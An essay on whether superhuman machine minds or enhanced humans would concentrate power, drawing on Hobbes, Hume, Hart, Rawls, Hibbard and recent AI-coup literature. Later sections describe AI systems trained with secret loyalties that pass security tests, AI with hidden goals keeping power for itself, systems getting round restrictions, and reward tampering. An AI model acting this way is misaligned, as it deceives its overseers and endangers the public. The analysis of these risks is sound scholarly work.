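# Whether Superhuman or Enhanced Minds Would Concentrate Power

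## Why roughly equal abilities matter to how people share power

Political philosophers have long argued that people accept common rules partly because nobody is strong or clever enough to do without the agreement of others. Progress in artificial intelligence and the prospect of altering human brains have led some writers to ask what would happen to government, law and everyday social equality if some minds became far more able than the rest. They disagree about how large the gap in ability could become, and about whether intelligence is what brings people to power.

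Power is concentrated, as the term is used here, when a few people or minds can decide matters for everyone else without needing their consent or help. A king who needs soldiers to fight and farmers to pay taxes has a great deal of power, but he has to keep enough of them willing to help.

Writers on the subject discuss several kinds of mind. An artificial intelligence (AI) is a system that people design and train on computers. An upload is a copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer and is detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking. The term "machine mind" covers both, since both run on computers. An enhanced human is a person whose mental ability has been raised well beyond the natural range by genetic, medical or electronic means. Any of these could in principle become a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all kinds of thinking.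 *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on legal personality, uses a stricter definition that includes only machines that surpass humans in every domain. The philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) observe in *Artificial Persons* that AI systems already approach or exceed human capabilities in a widening range of activities. Uploads and greatly enhanced humans remain proposals.

### Rules among near equals

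The classic argument from equal ability comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. At the start of chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker of mind than others, but argues that the differences are never so great that one person can claim a benefit that another could not claim as well. The weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023), a chapter on Hobbes's political thought, points out that he meant this of all adults, women as well as men.

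Hobbes finds people even more equal in mind than in strength. He argues that prudence is only experience, and that people who spend equal time on the same things gain equal experience of them. He sets aside "science", by which he means skill in reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it, and only in some matters. This is a large exception, because reasoning from general rules produces weapons and machines, and it is an obvious place for a machine mind to pull ahead.

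Hobbes offers a wry argument that people have equal wits. Most people will admit that many others are wittier or more learned than they are, but hardly anyone believes that many others are as wise. Hobbes says there is no better sign of an equal distribution than that "every man is contented with his share". This is poor evidence because, as Hobbes himself notes, people see their own wit close up and other people's at a distance. They would therefore be content with their share however unequal the shares were, and only measurement can settle how close to equal people are.

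In Hobbes's account, near-equality at first leads to conflict. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Each has reason to fear the other and therefore to strike first. People also fight for reputation, and without a common power over them, they live in a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes uses "war" to mean a standing readiness to fight, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody can win such a war for good. As the Hobbes scholar Kinch Hoekstra puts it, natural inequalities exist but do not settle into a stable hierarchy.

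Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life then incline people towards peace, and they can work out the terms by reasoning. Each person gives up the right to do whatever he likes, provided that others do the same, and keeps only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Later writers use "social contract" for such arrangements, meaning the laws, morals and conventions that members of a society use to regulate how they treat one another. Hobbes's contract sets up a sovereign whom everyone else must obey, and he did not conclude that people would or should share power evenly. In his argument, near-equality gives everyone a reason to join the agreement and makes everyone's agreement worth having.

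Hobbes also argued for treating people as equals even if they are not equal in fact. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of the same book, he disputes Aristotle's view that wiser people are fit by nature to command. He replies that very few people are so foolish that they would not rather govern themselves, and that those who think themselves wise hardly ever win when they try to settle the matter by force. Even if nature did make people unequal, he concludes, those who believe themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so the rest should grant those terms. This extends the argument to cover a good deal of real inequality, but not an unlimited amount, because refusing to make peace gives people bargaining power only if their hostility can do harm.

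The same limit applies to Hobbes's answer to the "fool", who asks why he should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes says that nobody can defend himself by his own strength or wit alone, so everyone needs allies, and allies have no reason to keep a known cheat. A mind that needed no allies would not have this reason to keep its promises.

### When one side cannot resist

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why God may rule without anyone's consent. He argues that people set up rulers by agreement because none of them could get dominion over the rest by force. If one man had had "Power Irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule them all at his own discretion. This reasoning applies to any being with such power, and it excludes human beings only because their abilities are roughly equal.

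A century later the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume held that rules of justice, above all those about property, exist because they are useful. He tested this by imagining conditions in which they would have no use, such as unlimited abundance, when nobody would bother with property, or a shipwreck, when nobody would respect it. He then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought we would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only by our permission. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which in his view requires some degree of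 equality.

The creatures in Hume's example can reason, but the rules of justice do not cover them because they have no way to hit back. His example therefore involves more than a gap in intelligence. A population far less intelligent than its rulers would not be in the creatures' position if it could still sabotage them or withhold something they need. Without either ability, it would have only their kindness to protect it.

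Hume's real examples suggest that compassion gives the weak only limited protection. His plainest example is animals. He also says that Europeans were tempted to "imagine" themselves equally far above the peoples he calls "barbarous Indians", and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity towards them. By his account, imagined superiority had the effect he expected of real superiority, and compassion did not restrain the Europeans. His other example is women, whom men in many nations reduced to something like slavery. He thinks women could commonly break this tyranny because it depended on men staying united, and men did not.

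The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart restated the argument without a state of nature in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He lists "approximate equality" among the plain facts that explain why every legal system restrains violence. He means that no individual can dominate others for long without cooperation, since even the strongest must sleep. The same fact makes punishment possible, because courts and police can restrain offenders only while the law's supporters are stronger than the people who break it.

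Hart also considered what would happen if some people were vastly more powerful than others. The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection. On Hart's account, this would end equal law but would not by itself give one person all the power. Because resources would be scarce, he expected several rival strong men, each with a following, who would sometimes fight and sometimes keep an uneasy peace for fear of losing. He based this model on relations between states, where huge differences in strength had kept the law away from any matter that a state regarded as vital.

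### Equal worth without equal ability

Whether some people can dominate others is a separate question from what people owe one another. Thomas Jefferson drew this distinction in a letter to Henri Grégoire in February 1809. Grégoire, a French opponent of slavery, had sent him a book on the writings of Black authors. Jefferson had earlier expressed doubts about the natural understanding of Black people, and he now said that he hoped to see those doubts completely refuted. But whatever their degree of talent, he wrote, "it is no measure of their rights," just as Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property. Jefferson owned slaves all his adult life. His principle seems right, but it did very little for them, because rights need enforcement even when the stronger party acknowledges them.

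Several traditions ground moral equality in something other than ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002), one important source of the idea in Western thought is the Christian belief that God loves all human beings. The American philosopher John Rawls grounded it in two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree counts as a full and equal member of society, and ability above that minimum does not raise a person's standing. Rawls thought the minimum was low enough that nearly every human meets it.

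Rawls nevertheless included Hobbes's point in his theory. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote his account of the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary, one of which is that people's powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. In Rawls's theory, people's moral powers entitle them to fair terms, and rough equality of power gives others a self-interested reason to offer those terms. Machine minds could remove that self-interested reason even though people would still be entitled to fair terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that even an AI of roughly human ability might copy itself easily, persist indefinitely and exist in numbers limited only by the available computing power. They leave open whether such a being would be roughly equal to a human in Rawls's sense.

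Equal ability does not guarantee equal treatment either. As Hart remarks, a workable society must protect some of its members from violence, but it need not protect all of them. Slave-owning societies denied this protection to people who were no less able than their owners.

A gap in ability could also damage equality without anyone being mistreated. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that democratic institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A superintelligence might weigh everyone's interests fairly and still fail this requirement if no citizen could follow its reasoning well enough to know that it was fair.

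### Unequal minds, unequal power and lasting power

There are at least three separate questions between the claim that some minds will be far more intelligent and the claim that those minds will rule permanently. A person could answer yes to any of these questions and no to the others.

Whether minds will become unequal depends on who gets the technology as well as on what it can do. If everyone received the same enhancement at about the same time, human ability would rise a great deal and no new gap would open.

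Another question is whether power follows intelligence. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) calls intelligence "the ultimate source of power in the world" and points to humans' dominance over other species. The claim is hard to dispute between species but much less clear among humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more peaceful state of nature than Hobbes's, in which people begin roughly equal, and private property and civil institutions then make great inequality and domination possible without anyone becoming more intelligent. Technology could have a similar effect. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) notes that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. The members of that group could have ordinary minds.

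Hobbes and Hart argued that no one person could keep the upper hand for long, because he has to sleep, depends on allies and can be killed. An enhanced human with a biological body would still have those weaknesses. An AI or an upload with copies in many places might have few of them, although it could still lose its lead if rivals caught up.

Hibbard holds that a large enough gap between minds would itself end social equality. A rival view is that whoever controls enough capable machines can take power even with an ordinary human mind, since the machines replace the workers and soldiers on whom rulers have always depended. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) makes the economic part of this argument, warning that a privileged few could monopolise the gains once human labour is redundant. Others expect power to stay dispersed because many people, firms,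 states and machine minds would still need and check one another.

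## The view that unequal minds would end social equality

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed his argument in several short works between 2005 and 2011. The fullest is a ten-page journal article. No single work contains every step, but put together the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Societies have moved over the centuries towards equal rights. They could do so because people have roughly equal intelligence and share social feelings such as sympathy and guilt.
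2. Intelligence is the ultimate source of power.
3. AI, uploading and enhancement will produce minds that differ in intelligence far more than natural human minds do.
4. Rich people will buy greater intelligence and use it to become richer, which will widen the differences further.
5. The most intelligent minds will know everyone else in detail and will speak languages that others cannot learn, so most people will lose any part in important decisions.
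6. Unequal legal rights will follow.
7. People who are already rich and powerful will want the largest minds for themselves, and power will corrupt them.

He concluded that a small group would come to rule everyone else unless society regulated the motives of any mind above the natural human level.

In 2005 Hibbard argued mainly from near-equality, the power of intelligence and the prospect of much cleverer machines. By 2008 he had added the purchase of intelligence, the loss of a common language and the threat to legal equality. In *Temptation*, Hibbard (2009) turned to the ambitions of powerful people. A workshop on the future of AI rejected that piece, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his own work. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) combined these ambitions with the wealth-intelligence loop, in which wealth buys intelligence and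 intelligence earns more wealth. He presented this version in a talk of less than six minutes.

### Three assumptions behind the social contract

In his 2005 paper, Hibbard attributed the trend towards equality to people's near-equal intelligence and to social feelings and mental habits that evolved because cooperation helped individuals survive. As evidence for the habits, he cited the Wason selection test, a logic puzzle that most people fail unless it is worded as a question about a social obligation. He inferred that human brains have processes specially suited to detecting cheating.

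By 2008 Hibbard had listed three assumptions that people rarely question. One is that people have similar intelligence, which they take for granted whenever they claim that a competitive economy gives everyone an equal opportunity. He knew that a chess champion like Garry Kasparov is exceptional, but he thought such differences were small compared with the abilities that all humans share. In his view, once some people had enlarged brains, or people had to compete against machines with such brains, the claim of equal opportunity would be plainly false.

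Lawmakers also count on people having similar motives, since a tax works as planned only if they can predict how people will respond. Natural humans mix self-interest with compassion, but an organisation that designs a mind can leave out the compassion. A company could build a mind that values only profit, or a government could build one that values only military power. Societies have ways of punishing cruel people, but nobody designed them for a superintelligence with no compassion at all.

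The remaining assumption is that everyone dies at a similar age. Pensions pay people until death and inheritance taxes reduce fortunes at death, so neither would work as intended for people who lived indefinitely.

Near-equality of minds cannot by itself explain why slavery declined, because slave-owning societies had it too. At most it made equal rights possible, and something else had to bring them about. Ending it would then remove one support of social equality, and the damage would depend on the others. Shared social feelings might still restrain an enhanced human. Hibbard put little trust in them, because he counted xenophobia, the fear and hatred of outsiders, among the social feelings humans evolved.

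*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the claim that intelligence is the source of power. It points out that physicists do not run the world, and suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with scientific intelligence than with height. This is a fair description of human politics, but it weakens Hibbard's argument less than it seems to. If all humans are close in intelligence, other factors will decide who gains power, just as height does little to explain who wins among professional basketball players. A much larger gap in intelligence could still be decisive. Hibbard also counted persuasion and organising other people as part of intelligence. The objection is stronger against anyone who expects an AI system to gain political power simply because it is brilliant at programming.

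### Buying a larger mind

Hibbard noted in 2008 that some people already have nearly a million times the wealth of an average person. Until now their money has bought them schooling, advisers and computers, but not a much better brain. He thought that if money could buy intelligence in proportion, and the rich used that intelligence for themselves and lived indefinitely, they would end up more or less owning the world.

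Hibbard modelled this idea more formally in his 2011 paper *Societies of Intelligent Agents*. The model represents people as agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which roughly corresponds to money. The agents can buy information from one another and can also buy more capacity to process it. Hibbard hypothesised that such a free market would be unstable, with the agents' levels of intelligence diverging widely. He did not simulate this economy, but cited as evidence his earlier work on contests in which programs tried to predict one another and gained or lost processing capacity according to how well they did.

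The loop would produce rulers only if extra intelligence earned more than it cost and other people couldn't catch up by buying the same thing later. The price of computing has fallen for decades. If the price of intelligence fell similarly, an ordinary buyer could soon afford what only a billionaire could afford a few years before. Whether the billionaire became a ruler would then depend on what he or she did during those years.

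### A mind that knows billions of people

Hibbard proposed the number of people a mind can know well as a more practical measure of very high intelligence than IQ, since nobody can say what an IQ of a million would mean. He put the human figure at about 200 and expected internet companies' servers to far exceed it. In 2008 Google already held the search histories of hundreds of millions of people, and he predicted that once its machines could converse, they would turn those histories into detailed models of individual minds. Economists and pollsters work from statistics about whole populations, but such a machine would know how almost every individual votes and spends, and could use that knowledge to influence them.

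This part of the argument does not require a machine to be wiser than a human. A program with an ordinary person's insight into character would do well on Hibbard's measure if it ran in millions of copies that shared what they learned. Part of the forecast has come true, since chatbots now talk with enormous numbers of people at once.

Knowing people doesn't guarantee being able to steer them, though. In his 2005 paper, Hibbard himself described minds as especially hard to predict because they make their own predictions and act on them, and he expected them to become harder to predict as intelligence rose. A voter who suspects manipulation, for example, can change her mind out of spite. But a party can gain power without predicting voters perfectly. If it could judge undecided voters slightly better than its opponents, it might win most close elections.

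How much this would concentrate power depends on how many organisations have the knowledge. Hibbard says that Baidu, the Chinese search company, faces the same temptations as Google, and he thought competition would make it harder for such companies to resist misusing what they knew. But several competing companies would also know about the same people, and each could block some of the others' plans.

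### Languages that some people could never learn

Hibbard argued in 2008 that a less intelligent person could not have a meaningful conversation with someone of radically greater intelligence. He expected the gap to be much larger than the one that keeps a young child from taking part in adult conversation. A superintelligence might grasp the dealings of a whole society in a single thought, and no one else would understand two such minds discussing politics. By 2011 he was putting the point more strongly. English speakers can learn French, but the most intelligent minds would speak languages that others could never learn, and this would "freeze most out of any role in social decisions".

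*Societies of Intelligent Agents* contains a definition that helps to pin this down. Hibbard imagines a learner who can listen to a teacher while both observe the same surroundings. Let V(taught) be the total reward the learner can expect with the teacher talking, and V(silent) the total with the teacher silent. The teacher is effective if

V(taught) / V(silent) ≥ C,

where C is a fixed number greater than 1. The learner has learned the language only if she can then go on to teach someone else just as effectively. He added this condition to rule out an oracle, a source that gives useful predictions without passing on the knowledge behind them. He also required sentences to be much shorter than the observations they sum up. "If you poke a wasp nest, expect a large negative reward" is a short sentence that can save somebody a long and painful course of study, provided they can recognise a wasp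 nest.

That last condition is the best reason to think that humans might be unable to understand some languages. A mind that could see patterns in the behaviour of a billion people might have single words for those patterns, and a listener who could not perceive them would not know what the words referred to. But Hibbard says only that differences in capacity could have this result, and does not show that they would.

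People can also understand things that are too long or complex to hold in their heads at once. A student can work through a long mathematical proof line by line, using definitions for each new term, and someone could work through a superintelligence's sentences in the same way. But some sentences might take years to understand, and a person who needed ten years to understand a proposal would have no influence on a vote next week. For political purposes, a language that is very slow to learn may therefore be as bad as one that nobody can learn.

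Machine interpreters are an obvious remedy that Hibbard does not consider in these works. An AI able to follow the discussion could explain it in ordinary language, answer questions and warn people when a proposal would hurt them. By his definition, this would be closer to an oracle than to a language, because listeners could act on what they heard without being able to reconstruct the reasoning. Most patients who take a doctor's advice are already in this position, but they can get a second opinion and see whether they recover. People could check interpreters in a similar way, by using several from rival makers and recording which predictions came true. This would probably be good enough for questions whose results appear within a few years, but much less useful for irreversible decisions. Relying on interpreters would also give a lot of power to whoever controlled them.

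People who cannot follow a discussion can also still have a say in the decision. Few voters can follow a central bank's economic models, but they can vote out a government when prices rise. Hibbard moves rather quickly from people being unable to follow a discussion to their having no say. He also needs to claim that the superior minds would take away, or find ways around, the votes and vetoes that ordinary people already have.

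Hibbard reasoned that if superintelligent minds had values like those of present-day humans, they would exclude less intelligent people from important decisions, as adults exclude children. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, gives a more careful version of this argument. Most people think that adults may set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand and from which the law bars children. It might then seem that people with much better ways of coordinating would be entitled to set up institutions too complicated for the rest of us.

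The comparison with children is weak in several ways. Children grow up, so their exclusion is temporary, whereas people without enhancement might stay excluded for life. Adults have all been children, and most of them love at least one child. Children have never had the vote, while ordinary adults would start out with votes, property and armies, which somebody would have to take away. In one respect, though, the comparison is stronger than Hibbard makes it, because it shows that people with power can shut others out without using a language the others cannot learn. Many fifteen-year-olds understand politics better than many adults do, but they still cannot vote in most countries.

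Douglas's other example, cognitively disabled adults, avoids some of these difficulties because their exclusion can be permanent. He also mentions the danger that the enhanced might become too different from ordinary people to sympathise with them. This would leave ordinary people in a worse position than children.

### Whether legal rights would follow ability

In the 2008 article, Hibbard wrote that a very wide range of intelligence would "certainly" lead to different legal rights and responsibilities. But in his slides for the same work he posed unequal rights as a question, and in 2011 he said only that they may come about. The more cautious wording fits his evidence better.

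That evidence consists of five precedents. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that executing intellectually disabled people is cruel and unusual punishment. Many jurisdictions do not hold a person responsible for a crime if a mental defect kept them from understanding that it was wrong. In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised people with intellectual disabilities. Many countries have a separate legal system for children. Animals have a very different legal status from humans.

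The Supreme Court's decision and the insanity defence protect people of lesser ability from punishment. Forced sterilisation attacked them, and it is the precedent that should worry anyone who might one day be among the less able. But in each of the human cases, the law treats some people differently because their ability falls below a line. Above that line the law ignores ability, so a professor has the same one vote as someone who struggled at school. Hibbard gives no example of a modern legal system that grants cleverer adults more rights than average ones. He would need to show that enhanced minds would draw a new line and put ordinary humans below it.

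Rawls's minimum for equal standing gives a reason why unequal minds should not end social equality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described the basis of human equality as a "range property", like being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. On this view, a superintelligence with the two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, would have the same rights as a human.

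*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) summarises a similar view held by the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Buchanan grounds the equal moral status of persons in their ability to hold one another accountable. He doubts that any higher status exists, and says nobody has explained which enhancement would produce one.

Others find this too convenient for humans. In Gray's account, Stan Husi objects that thresholds work in only one direction. If rationality matters to moral status, someone can stop being a person by losing enough of it, yet gaining the same amount is supposed to make no difference. Nicholas Agar argues that since people would sacrifice a rock before an animal and an animal before a person, perhaps they ought to sacrifice a person before some higher being, even if they could not understand what made it higher. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect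 Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that those who base moral status on respect for persons must themselves accept a higher threshold for the radically enhanced.

Husi's objection has a reasonable answer if the threshold marks a change in what beings can do together. Ordinary adults can make promises and take the blame for breaking them, which dogs cannot do. A far more intelligent being might keep its promises more reliably, but it would still be making promises. The answer would fail if enhancement brought a new kind of moral relationship that ordinary humans could not enter. Agar suggests that we could not recognise such a relationship, which makes his view hard to refute but leaves him with little to say in its favour. Gray argues instead that moral status depends on vulnerability. On this view, the enhanced would have a lower status than us, because they would probably learn to control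 their mental states and so become less vulnerable.

Buchanan worries most that people could have equal moral status but unequal rights. Gray reports that he draws a comparison with card games. People who can only play Go Fish, a children's game, have nothing to contribute to a game of bridge, and bridge players may leave them out. Enhanced people might likewise develop forms of cooperation too demanding for anyone else, and then either exclude the others or supervise them for their own protection. The comparison understates the harm of exclusion, because someone who cannot join a bridge game can play something else, while someone shut out of the only economy or legislature has no alternative.

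Another philosopher, Daniel Wikler, asked whether the enhanced could be justified in restricting ordinary people's liberties. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes his central example, in which people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms but become so as soon as they move to the city. The majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities. Those who cannot cope there need supervision, and the majority takes away some of their rights to keep them safe. Wikler thought that if enhanced people rearranged society to suit their own abilities, they would be within their rights to restrict ours in the same way. *Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) describes his answer as a tentative yes, in certain circumstances. It adds that Wikler, who never supposed people to be equal in ability, was concerned with equal civic status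 and with whether a person earns it by reaching a certain level or by comparing well enough with everyone else.

Wikler's farm shows how a fixed threshold could stop protecting people. Suppose full rights belong to anyone who can manage their own affairs. If contracts, jobs and money become harder to deal with, some people will no longer meet the standard, even though neither the rule nor their abilities have changed. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) answers Wikler from classical liberalism, the tradition that gives priority to individual liberty. It argues that this tradition allows competent people to restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict those of the cognitively normal. This resolves the problem only if "normal" people still count as competent after the world around them has changed.

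A better reply is that societies can often change people's surroundings instead of supervising everyone who has trouble with them. They build ramps for wheelchair users and publish official forms in plain language. An enhanced society would have far more ways to do this than ours, including machine assistants to help with contracts and tax returns. If it chose instead to make life unmanageable and then took away people's rights because they could not manage, it would have caused the incompetence it used as a reason.

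Wikler's case also differs from Hibbard's because it imagines an enhanced majority, which could reshape city life simply by living in it. Hibbard feared a small and very rich group. A minority could redesign everyone's institutions only if it already had a great deal of power, so unequal rights would then result from concentrated power more than cause it.

The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* calls worries about a divide largely illusory, arguing that existing political institutions will let enhanced and unenhanced people live together in peace. By contrast, Francis Fukuyama believes, according to Bostrom and Savulescu, that liberal democracy depends on an essence common to all humans, an undefined "factor X" that enhancement might destroy. Neither position makes clear how large a gap would be too large. Existing institutions could probably handle a modest one, since they already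 handle the differences between people today, but they would be much less reliable if enhanced people could safely ignore court orders.

### Why Hibbard feared an elite with AI more than AI itself

In 2005, Hibbard thought that if machines came to rule the world, they would more likely rule for a human elite than for themselves. He argued that engineers can choose a machine's motives, but evolution has already fixed human motives, which include selfishness and xenophobia. In his view, an uploaded person who kept ordinary human feelings would therefore threaten equality. By 2011 he had added that power corrupts, and he called the combination of superior intelligence and corruptible human nature the greatest threat from AI.

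*Temptation* describes how ordinary the first steps might look. A search company gathers knowledge about its users to serve them better, then notices that the same knowledge would be useful for political marketing. Leaders who bought robot soldiers to spare their own troops might be tempted to use the robots to stage a coup. The biggest temptation would be for rich and powerful people to put their own minds into the largest artificial brains and so dominate our region of the universe for millions or billions of years. Since the public already accepts enormous private fortunes, Hibbard feared that many people would see nothing wrong with this.

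He also thought the two dangers would get very different political responses. An AI that took control of all humans would be a disaster for the rich as well as the poor, so Hibbard expected political support for preventing it. He expected the same for "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its job. An AI that serves powerful people threatens everyone except them, and they have the most influence over policy.

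This is a shrewd point about incentives, but it assumes that engineers can give a machine the motives they choose. If they cannot, the danger from machines themselves is greater than Hibbard allowed. Competitors who all want to avoid a disaster may also fail to prevent one, because each can gain by moving faster than the others. The two dangers may be hard to tell apart at first. A machine built to care only about profit would serve its owners to begin with, but it would have no reason to spare them if they later got in the way.

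Hibbard's own work raises a further difficulty. In 2008 he quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says that a greater intelligence will always get round the restrictions a lesser one places on it. If so, an elite of ordinary humans could not count on controlling a superintelligence. Hibbard could reply that a machine with the right motives would not try to get round its restrictions. Or the elite might enlarge their own minds, closing the gap between them and the superintelligence.

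The 2011 abstract also allows for the possibility that people's own intelligence stays the same but the machines that serve them differ. The owner of the best machine would then understand its language no better than anyone else, so if he ruled, it would be because the machine obeyed him.

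## The view that controlling machines is enough to take power

The owner of an obedient machine can use its abilities without having a better mind himself. Several works published since 2025 start from this point. They argue that power has stayed partly shared because rulers need other people to work, pay taxes and follow orders, and that AI could soon make those people unnecessary.

Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI but writes in his own name, gives a short version of the argument in *These Parchment Barriers*. He says the state depends on the willing cooperation of its soldiers and police, the officials who run it and the taxpayers who fund it, and he quotes Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. But autonomous weapons may replace the soldiers, software may replace the officials, and data centres may produce the income that the state taxes, which would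 leave ordinary people with little to bargain with.

Hibbard noticed in 2008 that intelligent weapons could free a ruler from needing citizen soldiers, but his main argument was about minds that differ enormously. The newer argument doesn't require any human mind to change. A ruler could replace clerks and riot police with machines about as capable as they are, as long as he had enough of them. The danger could therefore arrive before superintelligence, and a ban on enhancing human brains would not prevent it. But this ruler has to trust his machines, some of which he may not understand, while someone who enlarges his own mind has less need to trust anyone else.

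Today's world is far from one that a few people control. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the world's three richest men already have about $1 trillion between them, and nearly six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company accounts for as much as 1%.

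### Coups that need few human accomplices

Coups often fail because too few people are willing to carry out the leaders' orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them deliberately moved slowly, and enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law within a few hours.

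*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI would remove this obstacle. It concludes that a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy, and names three risk factors.

The simplest case is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose a president automates the armed forces quickly, on the grounds that rival countries are doing the same. The machines follow the chain of command, which he heads. Human soldiers are supposed to refuse plainly illegal orders, but the machines will detain the legislature if he tells them to, unless someone has built the same refusal into them. He can be open about whom the machines obey, and only has to get them into service before other people insist on limits.

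A second risk factor is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company has no army, but he could have a system trained to serve him while appearing to serve its customers. The system would pass its security tests, and the government might install it in military equipment or government offices. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal system could pass its hidden loyalty on to them. The plotter would then have to corrupt only one generation of systems, perhaps years before the coup.

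The report also warns that a few executives or officials might keep for themselves AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. This would be most dangerous if AI speeds up AI research, since a project only a few months ahead could then gain a large lead in ability. The people giving the orders could be of ordinary intelligence, because this route relies heavily on the intelligence of the machines.

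Replacing people with copies of one AI system also changes how resistance works, because the copies will probably all respond to an order in the same way. A commander who orders ten thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd cannot be sure how many will obey, since each soldier decides individually. Uniform behavior helps a plotter who controls the system's training, but if its developers have trained it to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse. The design of a few systems could therefore matter as much as the conscience of an army does now.

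A plotter who replaces human helpers with machines loses the people who could have switched the machines off if they turned against him. An AI system with hidden goals could help him take power and then keep it for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but overconfident ones may ignore it. It also does little to protect everyone else, because an attempt that fails this way could leave the machines in charge. And the risk shrinks as engineers get better at making AI systems obey, which they have strong commercial reasons to do.

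Another objection is that software cannot occupy a building. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do most office work. Until those robots arrive, someone trying to seize power would still need human soldiers, but might need far fewer if AI systems could watch the opposition, disrupt its communications and do the work of government staff who had walked out. An elected leader who already commands the police would need the least extra force. The shortage of robots probably delays the danger more than it removes it, and gives legislatures some time to act.

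Courts, generals, opposition parties and foreign governments will also have AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a coup becomes likely when access is very unequal or when the AI systems' loyalties are hidden. Their argument is weakest when many groups have roughly equal systems and can inspect one another's. However, it does not require one group to be ahead in everything. A president whose loyal machines make up most of the army can arrest the opposition even if it has better advice.

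### A state that can do without its citizens' work

Drago and Laine describe a slower process that needs no coup. They call it the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", which is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government than their wealth would suggest. A government that depends on taxing people's work collects more when they are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. It also has to worry about what they will do if it treats them badly. A government funded by oil needs wells, a port and guards, so it can neglect the schools without losing much revenue, and it can use the oil money to buy off its opponents or lock them up.

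AI could put almost every government in this position. Drago and Laine begin with large companies, whose staff form a pyramid with many junior employees at the bottom. They imagine a system released in 2030 that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms first hire fewer graduates, then lay off the remaining juniors after a recession or a bad quarter. Better systems then replace middle managers and eventually everyone except the top executives. Firms that hold back lose business to rivals that automate. Drago and Laine think some boards might replace the executives too, though they call this their most speculative step.

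Drago and Laine extend their argument from companies to society as a whole. They argue that when machines can outdo even exceptional people, talent no longer helps anyone rise, and those who own capital, natural resources and AI systems keep their position. Companies and governments lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, who can no longer make them do so. Drago and Laine think incentives lead to this outcome by default, but they deny that it is inevitable.

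People's bargaining power depends heavily on how far automation goes. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero. In another scenario, the share falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. This is probably because once machines do everything else cheaply, the few remaining human tasks limit how much the economy can produce, which makes them valuable. A small set of jobs that machines could not do might therefore restore some bargaining power, if enough people could do them. Drago and Laine suggest that prestige, personal relationships and long-term planning may be hard to automate. They also expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow automation.

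Norway is a counterexample to the oil analogy. It found large oil reserves in the North Sea in 1969, remained a democracy and put much of the money into a public fund. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service, and it still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, businesses and army. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing work, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if the government did not need its citizens at all. Economists also still disagree about how much oil damages government, so the analogy is more useful for explaining the mechanism than as evidence for the forecast.

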